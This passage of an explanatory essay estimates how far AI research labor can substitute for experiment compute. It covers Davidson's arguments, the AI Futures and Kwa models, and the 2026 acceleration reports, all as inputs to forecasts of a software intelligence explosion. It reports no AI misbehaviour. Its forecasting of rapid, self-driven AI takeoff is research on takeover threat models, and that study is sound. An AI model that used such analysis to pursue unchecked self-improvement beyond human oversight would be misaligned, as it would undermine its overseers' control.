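We can use the missing number to tell whether people and compute are complements or substitutes. If σ is 1, the two gains multiply, and teams with double of both make 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 times the normal progress. If the missing number is 1.9, extra staff raised progress by 20% with normal compute but by 36% with double compute, so the inputs are complements and σ is about 0.45. If it is 1.6, extra staff raised progress by only 14% with double compute, so the inputs are substitutes and σ is about 3.1. The comparison has to use percentages because extra staff add more absolute progress when compute is plentiful even if σ is 1.

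The values 1.68 and 1.9 are too close to distinguish easily. If similar teams' results typically differ by about 30%, the lab would need around 100 teams in each group for the gap to be two standard errors wide. Multiplying the inputs by ten instead of two makes the gap about nine times as large on a logarithmic scale, so a few teams per group might be enough. A lab can run ten times as many AI agents for an experiment but can't hire ten times as many researchers, which is a better reason to use AI labor than its lower price.

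However, agents may use compute differently from people. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how AI research agents used simulated GPUs on nine tasks. Over 148 runs, 52% of GPU time went to work the answer needed and 22% to unneeded work, while the GPUs sat idle for the other 26%. The paper selected tasks on which waste persisted, so these figures probably overstate typical waste. Still, agents that leave chips idle will gain little from more chips, and a researcher running an experiment with them could mistake this effect of bad scheduling for a fact about research itself.

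A lab would also have to stop teams from getting around their compute allocations. OpenAI's security restrictions in August 2026 cut the GPUs assigned to its Astra-class models by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the lost usage. If researchers could move their work between projects this easily during an experiment, the low-compute groups would not be short of compute.

A survey of managers would avoid these practical problems, but it would need very precise answers, and surveys inside labs have not been very reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 and concluded that a staff survey about the company's models was weak evidence. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

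### Experiments run in 2026

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have varied research labor and experimental compute separately. The closest is probably a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss in an appendix. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train in record time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models started from the March 2026 record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run.

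METR compared the agents with human contributors, who needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The break-even point, where people would have achieved as much for the same money, was between $0 and $3,300 of spending, depending on the model.

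This shows how quickly returns to agent spending fall on one heavily optimized task, but does not give a value for σ, because each agent's costs combine inference with GPU time for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the agents used up the easy-to-find improvements. That seems more plausible than a shortage of experiments, since the agents stopped making progress with much of their budget left.

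*AIRA_2* (2026) varied two inputs, the number of AI agents working in parallel and how long they ran. But adding agents also added GPUs, so neither input was labor alone. The fitted formula also multiplies the contributions of agents and time before converting the product to a score. It therefore already assumes that the two gains multiply, which a two-by-two experiment would test.

*RSIGym* (2026) would make a proper test fairly simple. It gives a research agent a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and a researcher can change the budget while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. The researcher could fill in all four cells of the table by also varying the number of agents at each budget and counting the cost of running them separately.

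## The values takeoff modelers use instead

People who forecast an AI takeoff, the burst of progress that might follow once AI systems do the research, need a value of σ whether or not good data exist. Most of them start from something easier to picture. They ask how much faster progress would be with unlimited researchers and today's chips, and then calculate the ρ that gives this answer. Turning the ceiling formula around gives

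$$\rho = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln Y_{\max}}$$

where α is again the weight on compute. With equal weights, a ceiling of 10 times today's pace gives a ρ of −0.30, and a ceiling of 100 gives −0.15. In terms of σ these are 0.77 and 0.87, so modelers who disagree tenfold about the ceiling disagree by only 0.1 about the elasticity. A regression would need a standard error well under 0.05 to tell the two apart, and the smallest one that Whitfill and Wu report for raw compute is 0.10.

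The method's weakness is that nobody has ever seen a lab with unlimited researchers.

### Davidson's case for a ρ near zero

Davidson made the best-known argument of this kind in his note for Forethought, three months before Whitfill and Wu released their preprint. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases these judgments on his own thinking and on conversations with AI researchers about what a lab could do with abundant labor. It could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimize all the software used to build a model. He doesn't trust values of σ from manufacturing because a washing machine factory, for example, has much less to gain from such efforts.

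Davidson also points out that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones. Most studies measure how extra workers affect output within about a year. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms given more time invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks, which would make the long-run value the relevant one. That is only true if reorganizing research mostly takes thought. If a lab has to run experiments to find out which new methods work, the compute bottleneck applies to the reorganization too.

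Another of his reasons is that economists usually observe the ratio of labor to capital varying by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range, which is as good a reason to distrust a ρ of −0.1 as a ρ of −0.4. The panel of AI companies does cover a very large change in compute per worker, but compute per researcher rose over that decade and would fall in a takeoff.

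Davidson gives more weight to labs' ability to change how they improve AI. They might extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. Each route could have its own ρ, and a lab would shift its effort to whichever made the best use of cheap labor. A shortage of compute would therefore stop progress only if it blocked every route. A skeptic could answer that the routes needing little compute may also yield less progress, as Josephson's results on scale-dependent algorithms suggest.

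Davidson argues that enough AI researchers could replace compute completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He offers this as a toy example, and it has little practical relevance because AI researchers themselves run on chips and would use far more compute than the network they were imitating.

He puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. By an explosion he means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without new hardware. If software efficiency triples every year today, that is about ten and a half years of progress in one. A ceiling of 10 would therefore rule out an explosion even if ideas never got harder to find, and a ceiling of 32 would allow one only if the lab averaged at least a third of its top speed over the year.

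Davidson expects compute to matter eventually, but he thinks the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This somewhat understates the gap, because with 900 times the labor, progress is already three times as fast at 0 as at −0.2.

Someone who accepts all of this arithmetic can still argue that the ceiling is low. Davidson calls that position viable and worth exploring. The interviews with AI researchers don't rule it out either, since they suggested a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labor. The case for a ρ near zero depends mostly on a judgment about the ceiling, and well-informed people disagree about that.

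### What thirteen years of growth imply

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note offered some historical evidence that compute and researchers are not strong complements. The commenter said that since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet came out, compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude and the number of people working on frontier AI by three or four. If the two were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them nearly useless at some point.

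The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that labor and compute matter equally today, and that compute was 100,000 times scarcer relative to labor in 2012. The responsiveness of progress to labor in 2012 would then have been

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-5\rho}}$$

At a ρ of −0.4 this is 0.01, so doubling researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%. The commenter doubted that labor had mattered so little. The values of 0.09 at a ρ of −0.2 and 0.24 at −0.1 are easier to believe. The commenter also cited the growing share of lab budgets that goes to compute, which is the pattern behind the raw-compute estimate.

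One reply in the thread objected that the ratio of compute to labor was bound to change because their relative price had changed enormously. But σ depends on how far the ratio moved relative to the price, and a rough comparison still suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. If chips improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, they improved by 1.8 orders over 13 years. Even if researchers' pay also rose tenfold, the relative price moved by 2.8 orders while the ratio moved by about five, which implies a σ of about 1.8. The historical argument is therefore close to an informal version of the raw-compute regression, and it fails in the same way if a useful experiment now needs far more compute than it did in 2012.

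Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple CES model and shifted his estimate further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought the argument had less force if the compute input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number had not grown by orders of magnitude. He guessed that it had shrunk a little, while effective labor had grown perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort and declining quality. Starting from equal weights, a tenfold relative increase in labor at a ρ of −0.4 lowers labor's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.28. Experiments become scarcer, but researchers are still worth hiring, which Davidson considered roughly realistic.

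The same commenter imagined a rival to OpenAI with identical chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times slower and whose best researcher only matches OpenAI's median employee. The commenter asked why, if that company would progress about ten times slower, one with much faster and better staff would not progress ten times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, likewise argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or if they were ten times slower.

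The comparison is weaker evidence against a low ceiling than it seems, because the CES formula doesn't treat cuts and increases in labor symmetrically. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, cutting labor tenfold makes progress four times slower, while multiplying labor by ten makes it only 2.4 times faster. A skeptic can therefore accept that the cut would slow progress dramatically and still expect only a modest gain from the increase. It needn't be a coincidence that returns to labor fade just above today's level, since labs choose their mix of people and chips, and a lab that balances its spending will usually end up near the point where both are scarce.

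### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed forecast to use a CES formula for this problem is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December of that year by the group that had earlier published the AI 2027 forecast. It predicts when AI will automate all of a leading lab's coding, when it will match the best researchers, and how quickly superintelligence might follow. A summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong copy of the announcement, sets out the equations. Coding labor *L* and experiment compute *C* combine into what the modelers call experiment throughput:

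$$X = \left[\alpha\,(C^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The median value of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. The two inner exponents represent diminishing returns, so doubling experiment compute multiplies effective compute by only 1.57, and doubling the number of coders multiplies the effective number of coders by only 1.41.

Because of those exponents, 0.87 is not quite comparable with the estimates from the panel. It describes substitution between the two discounted inputs, while Whitfill and Wu measured actual compute and staff. Converted to actual quantities, the AI Futures median implies a σ between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on how a lab divides its spending. The modelers therefore assume that compute and staff are only slightly complementary.

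#### How two limits determine both ρ and the weight

One question about unlimited labor cannot determine ρ unless the modeler also assumes a weight for compute, as Davidson did when he set it to one half. A second question about unlimited compute and today's staff supplies the missing information. Write *Y_L* for the ceiling with unlimited labor and *Y_K* for the ceiling with unlimited compute. In a CES function whose inputs and output are all 1 today, these satisfy

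$$Y_L^{\,\rho} + Y_K^{\,\rho} = 1$$

According to the summary, the AI Futures modelers' 90% range for the first ceiling is 2 to 201. A ceiling of 2 would make compute a severe bottleneck almost immediately, while a ceiling of 201 would hardly limit the early stages of a takeoff. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 20. Combined with the median ρ, that implies a weight on compute of about 0.63 and a ceiling of about 600 with unlimited compute. The weight is within the range Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's budget. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on combining two central values that the modelers may not have meant to go together.

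According to the announcement, only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses. The announcement does not mention Whitfill and Wu's panel. The summary describes the estimates behind experiment throughput as answers about hypothetical cases, such as human researchers with ten times the compute or with unlimited labor. The values therefore come from the same kind of judgment as Davidson's, although the modelers are much more explicit about their uncertainty.

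#### Research taste

In the model, research depends on both coding and research taste, which is the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The modelers multiply throughput by taste, so better taste makes every experiment more valuable, and the CES function does not cap that gain. They assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. A lab at a throughput ceiling of 20 times today's level would work 74 times as fast as today if its taste also improved by a factor of 3.7.

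This matters most late in a takeoff, when more coding no longer helps because experiment compute is scarce. With forecaster Eli Lifland's median settings, taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

A commenter objected that taste isn't a general ability like intelligence, because researchers learn which experiments are worth running from the results of other experiments, and what they learn goes out of date as the field changes. If that is right, taste depends on experiments too, and an AI that reads every textbook would get a one-time gain and then need compute to improve further, as human researchers do. Multiplying by taste would then understate the bottleneck. Another commenter suggested that superhuman researchers might learn to run each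 experiment with less compute, which would ease the bottleneck. The throughput formula doesn't include this effect.

Including experiment compute moved the median forecast for automated coding by about a year compared with the group's earlier model, which treated labor as the only input to software progress. Lifland manually raises the model's probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might automate hardware production and partly because a lab with vast amounts of labor could turn to research that needs less compute. The second reason is also Davidson's argument about changing methods.

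### Models that avoid choosing a σ below 1

Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula (ρ = 0), which puts no ceiling on output. He notes that the AI Futures Project's own plausible range for ρ includes zero, and reports asking Lifland why the group didn't use that value. Lifland answered, roughly, that Cobb-Douglas allows infinite progress with infinite compute and a fixed number of researchers, which seemed implausible.

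Kwa was not convinced, and estimates that with infinite compute, researchers could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. That would already be a 100- to 1,000-fold speed-up, and progress might become even faster afterwards. If the ceiling with unlimited labor is 20, the two-limits equation gives a ρ between about −0.19 and −0.15 for Kwa's figures, very close to the AI Futures median. A different labor ceiling would give a different ρ, so the agreement is partly luck.

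Kwa also argues that the choice hardly matters, because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period the model covers. This holds for a 10-fold change, but less well for a 100-fold one. With equal weights and ten times the labor, Cobb-Douglas gives a speed-up of 3.2 and a ρ of −0.155 gives 2.9. With 100 times the labor, they give 10 and 6.7. Someone from the AI Futures side pointed out in a forum reply that the ratio can change by much more in their model, since it allows AI to automate coding completely.

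The objection noted earlier, that a CES function leaves out the effect of accumulated ideas, comes from a model posted on LessWrong in 2026. It starts instead from an equation based on Chad Jones's work on how societies produce ideas. In the notation used here, with *a*, *b*, β, χ and ψ as constants, the model amounts to

$$\dot{A} = B\,A^{-\beta}\,(A^{\chi}K)^{a}\,(A^{\psi}L)^{b}$$

The term with β makes ideas harder to find, χ measures how much past ideas improve the use of compute, and ψ measures how much they improve AI researchers. With physical compute fixed, everything collapses into

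$$\dot{A} = k\,A^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = a\chi + b\psi - \beta$$

and progress runs away if δ is above 1. The post treats the effect of ideas on AI researchers as the most important unknown, because nobody can yet measure it and other fields offer no precedent.

The criticism of CES is fair to anyone who treats the ceiling as the whole answer, but it doesn't apply to Whitfill and Wu, who put their CES function inside a growth equation in which ideas accumulate. The post acknowledges that the two can be combined this way. Its own equation multiplies powers of compute and labor, which makes it Cobb-Douglas and implicitly assumes σ = 1. The equation is useful for examining how strongly ideas improve each input, but it assumes an answer to the question about substitution.

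More recent work cites the panel but adopts neither of its numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites it for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labor. Chan and colleagues read it as suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do.

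### The values side by side

For each value, the table shows the maximum pace of research with unlimited labor and fixed compute, as a multiple of today's pace. The first ceiling weights labor and compute equally, and the second puts two thirds of the weight on compute.

| Source of the value | σ | ρ | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | about 0 | minus infinity | 1 | 1 |
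| Manufacturing, used by Epoch AI | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Davidson's range | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 32 to none | 7.6 to none |
| AI Futures median | 0.87 | −0.155 | 88 | 14 |
| Whitfill and Wu, adjusted prices as published | 0.89 | −0.12 | 325 | 30 |
| Kwa's model | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| The same adjusted estimate, recalculated | about 1.5 | 0.33 | none | none |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | none | none |

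Point estimates in this region are of little use. Lowering the published 0.89 by one standard error, to 0.79, cuts the equal-weight ceiling from 325 to 14.

The weight on compute, shown in the last column, matters as much as the choice of ρ. At a ρ of −0.2, raising that weight from one half to two thirds cuts the ceiling from 32 to under 8. To get the same reduction with equal weights, a modeler would have to lower ρ to −0.34, which is outside Davidson's range. Ho and Whitfill took a weight of two thirds from OpenAI's spending, so that value is not extreme.

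Davidson's range for ρ doesn't carry over to a more realistic weight, because he derived it from his judgment about ceilings by assuming equal weights. With two thirds of the weight on compute, a ceiling of at least 10 requires a ρ above −0.18, and a ceiling of at least 30 requires one above −0.12. A modeler who uses this weight and agrees with him about the ceilings should therefore use a narrower range, closer to zero, since a ρ of −0.2 would imply a ceiling that Davidson considers implausible.

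Compute's weight also matters when there is no ceiling. Kwa gives labor between 12% and 35% of the total weight. With constant returns, 900 times the labor would then speed up research by 2.3 to 11 times, compared with 30 times under equal weights. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on experimental compute alone, partly to simplify the model, so extra researchers add nothing whatever the value of σ.

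### What the acceleration reports of 2026 can show

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research that its effect on the pace of progress might provide evidence about σ. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

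Suppose that Anthropic's research compute had stayed on its earlier trend and that extra AI labor caused the entire doubling. With two thirds of the weight on compute, doubling the pace would take 4.7 times the trend level of labor if σ is 2.58, 8 times if σ is 1, and about 25 times if ρ is −0.4 (a σ of about 0.71). If σ is below about 0.63, no amount of extra labor would be enough. Even on these generous assumptions, the report would rule out only strong complementarity, and Epoch's 0.7 and all higher values would remain possible.

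However, compute also grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and in their calibration research staff and experimental compute both triple. When labor and compute grow by the same factor, a CES function gives the same increase in research for every value of σ. If Anthropic had twice as much research compute as its old trend predicted and twice as much effective labor, research would have doubled even if labor and compute were perfect complements. Separating these cases requires yearly figures for research compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

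Google DeepMind reported the opposite experience in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusually strong score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. Effective research labor may not have grown much, because people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If AI had raised that labor by 30%, a Cobb-Douglas formula with a one-third weight on labor would predict only 9% more research, which would be hard to notice in a trend. The lack of acceleration is therefore weak evidence that labor and compute are complements, with plenty of labor and too few experiments.

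The two reports could also differ because the companies measured different things, or because AI was helping more at Anthropic. Neither report gives the change in labor and the change in compute separately, so comparing them provides almost no evidence about σ. A larger acceleration may not help much. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a company whose AI improves can afford more chips, so the labs that gain the most AI labor will often add the most compute too. A lab that kept automating its research while a shortage of chips or power held its compute steady would be much more informative.
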